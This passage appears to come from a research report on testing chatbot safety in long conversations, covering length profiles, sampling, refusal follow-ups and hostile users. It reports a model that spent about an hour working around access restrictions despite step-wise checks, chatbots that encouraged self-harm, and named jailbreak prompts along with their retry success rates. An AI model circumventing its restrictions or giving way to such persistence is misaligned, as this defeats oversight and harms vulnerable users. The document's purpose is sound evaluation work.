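The 19 people took part because they felt harmed. They answered a call for volunteers, came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, or followed a journalist's referral. The researchers then excluded logs without signs of delusion. Any percentage from this sample therefore describes only people who felt harmed and whose logs showed signs of delusion.

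For example, the study found 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. Only three users sent five or more such messages, so the percentages may mostly describe how the chatbot responded to those three.

Another limit of the sample is that it shows how many harmed users had very long conversations (18 of 19), while a company forecasting harm needs to know how many users with very long conversations are harmed. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is harmed in this way and that 95 percent of them have had a conversation of more than 200 turns. If one percent of all users have had such a conversation, the risk among them is about 1 in 100. If ten percent have, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, and the 19 logs are equally compatible with both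 cases.

OpenAI has published some of the missing figures for ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures count people in distress, regardless of how the chatbot responded, and OpenAI did not break them down by conversation length. They are also hard to measure because the signs are so rare. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one message in 10,000, so a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 100 would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

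### What OpenAI changed after August 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

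The statement contains no failure rates and does not define "long". It is still good evidence that the problem exists, because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher and had little to gain from admitting it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes an earlier case, in which Microsoft temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after acknowledging that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

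One of OpenAI's first responses was to change which model answers. A week after the statement, it announced plans in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. By late September it was testing this routing on individual messages, according to a post by its head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) quotes. A conversation could then switch models partway through and switch back later. A 200-turn test of a single model would therefore differ from what users experience, so long tests need to run on the complete product.

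In October 2025 OpenAI reported its first measurements, estimating that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. It had built the set from real-world scenarios, choosing those most likely to cause failures. Morrin describes an accompanying graph of a 40-turn test on requests for suicide and self-harm instructions. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was steadier. This test is the most direct published evidence that a company reduced drift in a deployed chatbot, though it covers one kind of request and stops at 40 turns.

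In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent average traffic. The tests are closer to a worst case, and typically consist of very long conversations in which some earlier replies are bad ones from past models. They measure something close to the recovery that Mehta and colleagues want tested. To make a forecast from the results, a company would also need to know how often real conversations become like the ones in the tests.

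The next major change dealt with risks that build up across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, introduced safety summaries. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT consults them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. If a user hints in one chat that they intend to hurt someone and asks a related but innocent-looking question in the next, ChatGPT can now connect the two.

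GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. In tests designed to imitate high-risk situations across several conversations, its safe responses improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI had also trained its models to use context better within one conversation. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others.

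OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the improvements are hard to interpret. A 50 percent rise could take safe responses from 60 to 90 percent, which would cut failures by three-quarters, or from 20 to 30 percent, which would leave most failures in place. The starting rate cannot have been above 67 percent, because a higher rate could not rise by half. The models that scored over 95 percent in October must therefore have faced a different or easier test. This difference is understandable because the company deliberately picks cases that its models still get wrong, but outsiders cannot combine the two results into a trend.

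Safety summaries also complicate testing because they are never used when a tester starts every conversation with a fresh account. Some test users therefore need a history of earlier conversations.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Agents can misbehave without a long exchange with a user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods, the same model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use within the company and then saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

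The model worked around restrictions on what it could access. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when blocked, but this one kept trying. In one case it took about an hour to get past a restriction, so a test that ended after ten minutes would have recorded good behaviour. Checking actions one at a time didn't reliably help, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

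OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, much as Canaverde and colleagues found in 50-turn chats, and trained the model to retain them better. A new monitor now reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the work. When OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses low in severity. It then restored limited access. In July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but it did not give the old or new failure rates.

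In explaining the new tests, OpenAI argues that an evaluation "should reflect the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". This is very close to Musa's operational profile. But tests built from incidents reflect how the model has failed rather than how people use it. In Zhao's terms, they are debug tests. OpenAI reports that better results on them led to safer behaviour in deployment, which is a good reason to keep them. A company that wants to forecast its model's failure rate needs a second set of tests drawn from ordinary use.

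The case also shows a problem with counting turns. An agent may work for days on a single user message, but under the chatbot definition that is a one-turn conversation, which would fall in the imaginary assistant's shortest class. For agents, the profile has to use steps or working time instead.

### What real use adds to experiments

Real logs contain situations a test designer is unlikely to invent. One of the 19 users had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Another began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing the chatbot was a conscious version of one of the characters. A limit on conversation length would not have stopped the first user, and a test that opened with a delusional claim would have missed how the second user's belief developed.

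Judging by logs, typical tests are also far too short. Morrin notes that many newer multi-turn tests use five turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Salmani and Lewis found that most of the decline under hostile pressure comes within six turns, so five turns may be nearly enough to test for that failure. There is no similar evidence that short tests are enough for delusions that build up over weeks.

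Researchers cannot tell from a log what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently, because each logged conversation happened only once. In an experiment, they can change one reply and run the conversation again. The transcript is also an incomplete record of harm, so a grader who sees nothing else can pass a conversation that harmed the user. As Morrin points out, two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and a user may lose sleep or withdraw from friends without the chatbot producing an obviously unsafe message.

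Long conversations that went well are the largest gap in the donated data. People who talk to a chatbot for 300 turns about a novel or a software project and come away satisfied have no reason to contact a support group or a journalist. But a company has to count their conversations as well to learn how risky a 300-turn conversation is. Simulated conversations don't fill this gap because, according to Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Simulations*, most safety tests of mental health chatbots use small simulated sets whose relationship to real usage is unknown.

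## Measuring how long real conversations are

A company that wants test conversations of realistic length must first measure its real ones. The result depends on how it defines length, how it decides where a conversation ends, and how it treats conversations still in progress. Public datasets differ in these choices and come from very different users, so their average lengths range from under two turns to nearly three hundred.

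### Choosing a unit

The number of turns in a conversation is a poor guide to how much text the model has to read. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations with OpenAI models, in which the average turn had roughly 740 tokens. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that people had shared publicly, in which the average turn had 1,250 tokens. Ten turns of average length therefore come to about 7,400 tokens in *WildChat* and 12,500 in *ShareChat*.

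A conversation with few turns can still span many hours. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The average conversation had six turns but lasted 16.6 hours, so people evidently leave a chat and come back to it. Elapsed time matters for harms that build up in the user, such as lost sleep, and for agents that work for a long time on one message.

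The longest possible unit is everything a person has ever written to the assistant. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released the histories of ten people who used a companion app for up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4 percent of the users' messages needed anything from outside the current thread. When a message did depend on something said earlier, the earlier message was a median of 2,157 messages back. Tests confined to one thread would suit nearly all of these messages but miss the few that depend on earlier threads.

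For most chatbots, turns are still the best main unit. If the company also stores token counts, timestamps and an anonymous user identifier, it can work out the other measures later.

### Where a conversation ends

Web analysts usually end a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014) compared many kinds of online activity and found that a one-hour cutoff suits most of them. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of household browsing records, applies a one-hour cutoff to ChatGPT, counting a new session when someone reopens a conversation after more than an hour. This cutoff split 263,008 conversations into 409,133 sessions.

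The exact cut-off made little difference. A 30-minute rule produced 4.9 percent more sessions and a two-hour rule 4.4 percent fewer. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, found similar results with limits of 30, 60 and 90 minutes. Splitting conversations at all matters much more, reducing the average length in the browsing study by over a third.

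For testing behavioural drift, it is a mistake to split a thread by inactivity instead of measuring it whole. When a user returns after a break of any length, the model normally receives the earlier turns as input again. Splitting might turn a 300-turn thread written over two weeks into thirty sessions of ten turns, although the last reply could depend on text from any of them.

Another option is to split by topic. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, did this with over 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 Americans had sent to ChatGPT and Gemini. They left sessions of up to ten prompts whole. In longer sessions, they grouped consecutive prompts that shared uncommon words and started a new "subchat" at any longer prompt that shared none. This produced about 395,000 subchats, with an average of 2.8 prompts each.

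Splitting long sessions into subchats is reasonable for the study's purpose, which was to learn how people discuss money and health. It would be badly misleading as a measure of length for tests, because only the long sessions are cut up. It would also hide memory failures. In the test where a user mentions cat hair and asks for flowers forty turns later, the two messages would probably end up in different subchats.

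Threads can also understate length. Some users who run into trouble open a new chat and paste in a summary of the old one. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and found that users restarted within the same thread in 0.8 percent of the conversations that hit some difficulty. The researchers could not see how many people left for a new thread, but a company can find out by checking whether a user's opening message repeats text from an earlier chat.

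### Conversations that are still going

Some conversations are still unfinished when a company exports its logs. Treating their current length as final underestimates how long conversations are, and the error mostly affects long conversations because they stay open longest. The simplest remedy is to take every conversation that began in a given week and count its turns a fixed time later, such as 30 days. A single day would be too short, because the standard deviation of a conversation's duration in the ChatGPT histories was about eight days.

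Selecting every conversation that was active on a given day causes the opposite error. A conversation that someone returns to on ten different days has ten times as many chances to be in the sample as one that ends within minutes.

A company that cannot wait 30 days can estimate how often conversations continue from each turn to the next. Suppose 100 conversations have reached turn 50. Sixty went on to turn 51, 20 have been silent for a month, and 20 had their fiftieth turn yesterday. Leaving out the last group, which may still continue, gives a continuation rate of 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, whereas counting it as finished would give 60 percent. Multiplying the rates calculated this way from turn 1 upwards gives the share of conversations that reach a given length. The estimate will be somewhat high, because a quick reply counts as a continuation at once, while an ending takes a month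 to confirm.

In some studies, the researchers limit how long conversations can last. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to complete two tasks of their choice with a chatbot, with ten minutes for each task. The median conversation had eight messages, or about four turns. That figure partly reflects the time limit, and participants also spent some of the ten minutes writing down their thoughts about each message.

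### Why one average is not enough

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 47 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had donated. The mean length was 564 messages (about 282 turns) and the median was 30 (about 15 turns). A few very long conversations accounted for nearly all of the difference. A test suite of 282-turn conversations would resemble hardly any of the 47, while a suite of 15-turn conversations would leave out the long ones that contain most of the text. The logs of the 19 harmed users had a similar gap between mean and median.

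Averages also hide differences between products. In ShareChat, the mean was 5.3 turns for ChatGPT, 4.9 for Gemini, 4.5 for Claude, 3.7 for Grok and 1.4 for the search assistant Perplexity. The overall mean of 4.6 mostly reflects ChatGPT, which supplied 72 percent of the conversations.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, reanalysed the English conversations and also reported medians. They counted only answers that the user replied to, which excludes one-turn conversations and shortens every other conversation by one turn. With that turn added back, the mean was 12.2 turns for Gemini, 8.5 for ChatGPT and 7.2 for Grok, and the median was four for all three. Among conversations of more than one turn, the typical length was therefore the same on all three products, and the means differed because of the longest conversations.

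A useful report therefore gives several quantiles for each product, such as the median and the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, along with the number of conversations. The number matters because estimating extreme quantiles takes a lot of data. ShareChat has 946 conversations with Claude, so the 99.9th percentile for Claude would depend on a single conversation.

Figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how much a company can miss by tracking only the middle of the distribution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the agent works after each user message before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th also stayed about the same. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under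 25 minutes to over 45.

From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work. Whatever the cause, the distribution of lengths can change within weeks even when the model's abilities stay the same.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April and counts actions instead of minutes. A typical session had about four turns, which makes it look like a short chat when measured by turns. But each user message led to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than 100. Messages from users whom the company's classifier rated as experts led to 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices. The analysis leaves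 out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which may well include some of the longest runs.

### What the public data show

The table gives lengths in turns, converted where a source counted single messages. Means marked "about" come from dividing the published totals.

| Source | Conversations covered | Mean turns | Median turns | How they entered the data |
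| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023–24 | 2.5 | 1 | Free access in return for consent |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Bing Copilot, 2024 | about 2.3 | not given | Random sample of new users' chats |
| Guo | 52 models, 2023–25 | about 3.5 | not given | Seven older datasets, pooled |
| Yan and colleagues | Five chatbots, 2023–25 | 4.6 | not given | Links that users made public |
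| Jin and colleagues | 20 models, 2026 | about 4 | about 4 | Paid ten-minute tasks |
| Karnam and colleagues | ChatGPT, 2022–26 | 6.0 | not given | Regular users paid for their histories |
| Shao and colleagues | Claude.ai, 2026 | 6.5 to 12.4 | not given | Random sample of company data |
| Chu and colleagues | Character.AI | about 32 | 16 | Users chose what to donate |
| Chu and colleagues | Replika | about 282 | 15 | Users chose what to donate |

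Heavy users push the averages up. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days also sent more messages per conversation. Their random sample of conversations averaged about 2.3 turns. A second sample, with roughly equal numbers of users at every level of activity, contained far more heavy users and averaged 3.0 turns.

The ChatGPT histories come only from people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so their average of six turns is too high for the general public. But this requirement explains only part of the difference from WildChat. When Karnam and colleagues applied it to a later, larger version of WildChat, the average rose from 1.7 to 2.6 turns, still less than half the ChatGPT figure.

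The rest probably comes from the way WildChat worked. It offered free access to OpenAI's models on a website that required no account, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. People who knew that strangers might read their chats had a reason to leave out private matters. The offer also attracted people who wanted free computing. Hicke and Tomlinson found many prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation, which look more like automated requests than conversation. WildChat's software also stored each turn separately and later reassembled the turns into conversations by matching text and internet addresses, so any missed match would split one long conversation into two shorter ones.

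Shared and donated conversations have a different bias. People share a chat because it is funny, useful or alarming, and nobody knows how the length of such chats compares with the rest. Researchers can add further bias when they choose which conversations to keep. Chu and colleagues started with 553 donated companion conversations and kept 145 after removing role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and conversations too short to be meaningful. The medians of 15 and 16 turns are therefore too high for companion apps in general, unless the removed role-play was unusually long.

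Company data avoid most of these problems, but outsiders can use only what the company releases. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that no independent source can corroborate companies' usage reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets. The collection is independent of the companies, but its average of 3.5 turns depends on which datasets it includes and in what proportions.

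In the Claude.ai study, conversations about trivial, private tasks averaged 6.5 turns, while those about irreversible or high-stakes matters, such as contracts, averaged 12.4. If that holds for other chatbots, long conversations deserve more testing than their share of all conversations would justify, because mistakes in them have worse consequences. But Shao and colleagues received only aggregated data from Anthropic, and they do not define a turn. If they counted each message as a turn, the averages would be only about 3 and 6 exchanges, each consisting of a user message and a reply. Anthropic had also removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which were under 5 percent of the total. This excluded many of the hostile users a safety tester would want to know about.

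Most of these datasets also don't record what an assistant remembered from other threads. In an experiment included in Chu and colleagues' data, 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a version of GPT-4.1 with persistent memory. The average conversation had about 19 turns, but the average participant exchanged about 65 turns with the model in total. By the last week, the model could draw on all the earlier conversations, even in a chat that looked short in the logs.

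A company's profile of conversation lengths can also become outdated within months, even if existing users carry on as before. During six months of 2024, the average number of user messages per Bing Copilot conversation rose by about half. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the increase came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

### A length profile for the imaginary assistant

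The length classes in the earlier examples were invented. WildChat provides a better basis for a length profile, because it reports that 59 percent of conversations had one turn and 3.7 percent had more than ten. From here on, the imaginary assistant has 10 million conversations a week, with the lengths in the following table. The earlier failure rates do not apply to these new classes.

| Length class | Share of conversations | Mean turns | Conversations per week | Turns per week | Share of turns |
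| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 turn | 59% | 1 | 5,900,000 | 5,900,000 | 22.6% |
| 2 to 10 turns | 37.3% | 3 | 3,730,000 | 11,190,000 | 42.9% |
| 11 to 50 turns | 3.5% | 20 | 350,000 | 7,000,000 | 26.8% |
| More than 50 turns | 0.2% | 100 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 7.7% |
| All | 100% | 2.61 | 10,000,000 | 26,090,000 | 100% |

The mean length within each class is an assumption, and so is the split of the 3.7 percent into 3.5 and 0.2. We can partly check these assumptions against WildChat's overall mean of 2.54 turns. If the table is right about conversations of up to ten turns, longer ones must average about 22 turns to produce that mean. The assumed classes give an average of 24, which is slightly too high.

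The check cannot show how many conversations go past 50 turns. Moving another 0.2 percent of all conversations from the third class to the longest one would nearly double the longest class's share of turns, to 14 percent. The profile's conversations are also probably too short overall for an assistant in 2026, since those in the recent ChatGPT and Claude data are longer. The profile is good enough for worked examples, but a company would use its own counts.

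### Sampling turns or sampling conversations

If testers draw 1,000 conversations at random from the assistant's logs, on average they get 590 with one turn, 373 with two to ten, 35 with 11 to 50, and only two with more than 50.

If they draw 1,000 turns from the same logs instead, the four classes supply 226, 429, 268 and 77. The longest class now provides 7.7 percent of the sample instead of 0.2 percent, because a conversation of 100 turns has 100 chances to be picked. Statisticians call this *length-biased sampling*.

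The size of the effect depends on how much lengths vary. If conversations have mean length μ and standard deviation σ, a randomly drawn turn comes from a conversation whose average length is

μ + σ² / μ

Conversations in the donated ChatGPT histories have a mean length of 6.0 turns and a standard deviation of 17.8, so a randomly chosen reply comes from a conversation that is, on average, about 59 turns long, nearly ten times the mean.

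Anthropic ran into this bias when it studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it sampled single tool calls. It acknowledges that this method overrepresents software agents that edit files repeatedly, compared with agents that finish in a few steps. The results therefore describe the volume of agent activity rather than the range of ways people use agents.

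A sample of conversations is the right basis for estimating how many conversations contain a failure, while a sample of turns is right for estimating how often a reply is bad. Testers with a sample of turns can make it represent conversations by weighting each turn by one divided by the length of its conversation. In the example, the 77 turns from the longest class then count for 0.77 out of a total of about 383, which brings the class back to 0.2 percent.

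A sample of turns also gives testers little data on late behaviour, because a turn from a 100-turn conversation is as likely to be the fifth as the ninety-fifth. If every conversation in the longest class had exactly 100 turns, only about 38 of the 1,000 sampled turns would come after turn 50. Testers who want to study those turns have to select them deliberately.

Testers also have to choose between sampling users and sampling messages. In the companion-app histories, two of the ten users account for 73 percent of all messages, so a failure rate calculated from messages would mostly reflect how the app treats those two people. Drawing users at random would select one of them only a fifth of the time.

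## Adding persistent and hostile users to the profile

Two conversations of 60 turns can test a model in very different ways. In one, a programmer keeps pasting in error messages until the code runs. In the other, someone asks how to build a weapon, gets a refusal, and spends the next 59 turns trying to get the model to answer. A profile that records only length puts both in the same class, and a tester who fills that class with coding sessions won't find out whether the model keeps refusing.

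The profile therefore needs two more properties. *Persistence* is how much a user continues, repeats or reframes a request after the model refuses or fails. *Intent* is what the user seems to want. A *hostile* user seems to want the model to do something harmful or break its rules.

Testers have to record persistence and hostility together with length, because separate totals don't show how the three combine. Suppose that 1 percent of the imaginary assistant's 10 million weekly conversations are hostile and 0.2 percent go past 50 turns. If hostility and length were unrelated, 200 conversations a week would be both hostile and that long, but if hostile users account for a tenth of the conversations past 50 turns, the number is 2,000.

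Persistence is also a poor sign of hostility. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. About 28 percent had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. They were about equally likely to cite entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and a wish for specific information. One was writing a book with a gory scene. The 28 percent is a share of users, so it cannot go into a profile of conversations. Someone who tried this once in a year of daily use adds very little to the hostile share of conversations.

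Many persistent users have never had a request refused. In the small pilot study for *MonitrLLM* (2026), 80 percent of coding and debugging conversations went beyond the first exchange. One participant sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, although about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate.

### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gives the most detailed account from real logs, using WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people try out and compare models. In 3,046 conversations, the model refused the opening request and the user sent another message. A language model sorted these follow-up messages, along with a sample of messages that users sent after the model had answered.

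| User's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to get around the model's rules | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

The percentages leave out empty messages, which made up 13 percent of messages sent after a refusal and 41 percent in one group of GPT-3.5 conversations. An empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check, that reply often contained what the model had just refused. A labeller who discards empty messages as noise would miss the easiest way to repeat a request.

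The table covers only users who stayed. Models' replies vary randomly, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how many users leave because of a refusal. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and user group, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Comparing users who were refused with users who were answered would have exaggerated the effect for some models. For the older open model Koala-13b, the raw gap was 21 points and the adjusted gap was 3, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply.

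The profile depends partly on the model. A new version that refuses more often will change how many conversations continue and what users do in them, even if the same people arrive with the same requests.

These shares may not apply to a commercial chatbot in 2026. The logs date from 2023 to 2025, and Kireyev kept only prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe models and enter many adversarial and explicit prompts near the start.

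Users who seem to leave may just be opening a new thread. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) traced how WildChat users revised 275,635 requests for stories. After a model refused a sensitive request, 17 percent of the prompts that followed repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8 percent after an answer. Users who retried in both the original thread and a new one got past the refusal in 7 percent and 28 percent of retries, respectively. In a log organised by thread, this persistence looks like a series of short, unrelated conversations.

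Deshmukh and colleagues found that 94 percent of revised prompts were in a different thread from the original. That figure probably overstates the share for chatbot use in general, because the researchers looked for near-copies of earlier prompts and ignored short follow-ups, such as a request to make the story about a cat.

They also found that when a series of related prompts contained a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's rules), the series began with one 83 percent of the time. A test in which the user turns hostile only after a refusal would miss most of these series. Series with sexually explicit or similar content were 1.78 times as large as the same users' other series, and still 1.54 times as large where the model never refused. A long run of explicit requests is therefore weak evidence that someone is trying to get around the model's safeguards.

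Other users go elsewhere. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about mental health support, one participant switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, while others came to accept the refusal. Both outcomes would look the same in OpenAI's logs.

Persistence seems to be a trait of whole conversations more than of single messages. In nearly half a million replies to chatbots, Biswas and Lin found that users disputed an answer 24.6 percentage points more often right after a dispute than right after accepting an answer. Shuffling the order of replies within each conversation left 18.3 of those points, so about three-quarters of the gap comes from differences between conversations in how often users dispute answers. Only a small fraction of the answers were refusals, but the result is still a reason to make a simulated user persistent for a whole conversation instead of deciding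 at every turn whether it will persist.

### Labelling a company's own logs

A company can start by finding every refusal, including partial ones, and linking each to the user's later messages in any thread. The labeller then records what the user did next. Linking the messages requires account identifiers. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat's scrambled internet addresses identify users much less reliably than the logins and cookies in their Bing Copilot data.

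| Action | What to look for | What it can be confused with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves | No related message in any thread for a fixed time, such as 30 days | A move to another chatbot |
| Repeats | The same text again, an empty message or the "regenerate" button | A resend after a technical fault |
| Rephrases | The same request in new words | Correcting a misunderstanding |
| Escalates | Role-play, invented credentials, threats or orders to ignore the rules | Genuine fiction or real credentials |
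| Starts a new thread | A similar request in a new conversation | A new request on the same subject |
| Changes the subject | An unrelated request in the same thread | An innocent-looking step towards the same goal |

A user can do several of these in turn, so the labeller should record the whole sequence and the number of attempts. This helps distinguish a nurse who rephrases a question about drug doses once from someone who tries twelve false identities.

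Intent needs a separate label, based on everything the user wrote in the linked threads. The values benign, hostile and unclear are enough to start with. The label should not depend on how often the user tried, or persistence and intent will match because of how they were defined. It should not rely on rude language either, because angry customers swear at chatbots and a careful attacker may be polite.

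Labelling errors can change the shares a great deal when the behaviour is rare:

measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

If 1 percent of conversations are hostile, and a classifier catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, the measured share is 1.79 percent. A company that knows both error rates can calculate the true share from the measured one. Checking only flagged conversations isn't enough to find those rates. Biswas and Lin had a person review 200 replies that their classifier had marked as challenges, and the classifier was right about 92 percent of them, but they don't know how many challenges it missed. If it marked 2 percent of all replies and was right about 92 percent of those, the true share would be 1.84 percent if it missed no challenges and 3.68 percent if it missed half.

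Classifier errors can also create a false link between hostility and length. A classifier that reads one turn at a time and wrongly flags 1 turn in 1,000 will flag 0.3 percent of innocent three-turn conversations and 9.5 percent of innocent 100-turn ones. Evaluators can correct for this by having people label a random sample from each length class, including conversations the classifier did not flag, and adjusting each class separately.

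Some counts disagree because they use different definitions. Kireyev counted 978 refusals in one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations, while a second classifier counted 339, probably because the model often declined only part of a request. Two toxicity detectors Zhao and colleagues ran on WildChat flagged 8.1 and 6.1 percent of user turns, but only 3.7 percent were flagged by both. Sexual content accounted for 88.5 percent of the turns one detector flagged, so neither rate is much help in estimating how many users were seeking weapons advice.

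### A joint profile for the imaginary assistant

The next table divides the imaginary assistant's weekly conversations by length, persistence and intent. The row totals are the ones used so far, and the split within each row is invented. To keep the table small, we assume that labellers have resolved the unclear cases.

| Length class | Benign, not persistent | Benign, persistent | Hostile, not persistent | Hostile, persistent |
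| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 turn | 5,860,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 2 to 10 turns | 3,532,000 | 150,000 | 15,000 | 33,000 |
| 11 to 50 turns | 315,000 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| More than 50 turns | 16,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All | 9,723,000 | 177,000 | 57,000 | 43,000 |

Four in five persistent conversations are benign, so a suite that made all its persistent users hostile would never test how the assistant treats a nurse who asks twice. Hostile users take part in 1 percent of all conversations and 10 percent of the longest ones. The one-turn row has zeros for persistent users because each thread is counted separately. Some of the 40,000 hostile one-turn conversations may be retries by the same few people, and a company that links threads could count them as persistent.

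### Random users and strategic attackers

Testers can treat ordinary users as random draws from such a table because those users don't choose their questions to find the model's weak points. The share of each kind of use is therefore roughly independent of the failure rate within it, so a tester can measure the two separately and multiply them.

How often attackers use a trick depends on how well it works. Suppose 90 percent of hostile users try an old trick that works on the new model 1 percent of the time, and 10 percent try a new one that works 60 percent of the time. The weighted failure rate is 6.9 percent. Once word spreads and everyone uses the new trick, the rate rises to 60 percent, even though the model and the users are the same. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) makes this objection to standard testing in general, which assumes that the data a system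 meets in operation will resemble the data its designers collected.

Terrorism analysts have had the same argument. Rios and Rios Insua recount that Ezell and colleagues defended using ordinary probabilistic risk assessment for attacks, while Cox and Brown objected that it models terrorists much like random accidents. The choice affects how a defender should divide a limited budget between sites. According to *Nature plays with dice*, a defender facing chance should fund the priority sites where the money has the most impact, but one facing a strategic opponent should spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. A test suite drawn only from past use resembles the defence against chance.

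Including observed attackers at their natural rate still makes sense, because their conversations are part of the traffic and a forecast that leaves them out will be too low. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) add that testers who ignore the operational profile may waste their budget on attacks that almost never happen.

Many real attackers are also not very strategic. In WildChat's logs from 2023 and 2024, one copied jailbreak prompt called Narotica appeared 3,903 times from 211 internet addresses, and another, Do Anything Now, appeared 2,337 times from 531. These counts are out of date because both the prompts and the models have changed, but they show people reusing prompts that others had written. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) makes a similar assumption in a simulation where novices pick well-known prompts and experienced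 users follow the latest ones.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, go further and argue that human ingenuity limits real attacks. They analyzed 2.2 million logged conversations, some from hacking events, and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal chats on measures such as vocabulary and predictability. In their data, however, any conversation in which the user's text is toxic counts as an attempt, whatever the user wanted, while a polite request for weapon instructions would count as normal. Simply worded attacks can also work very well, so the result is weak evidence about whether attackers adapt. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that experts might develop stronger attacks that ordinary users then copy.

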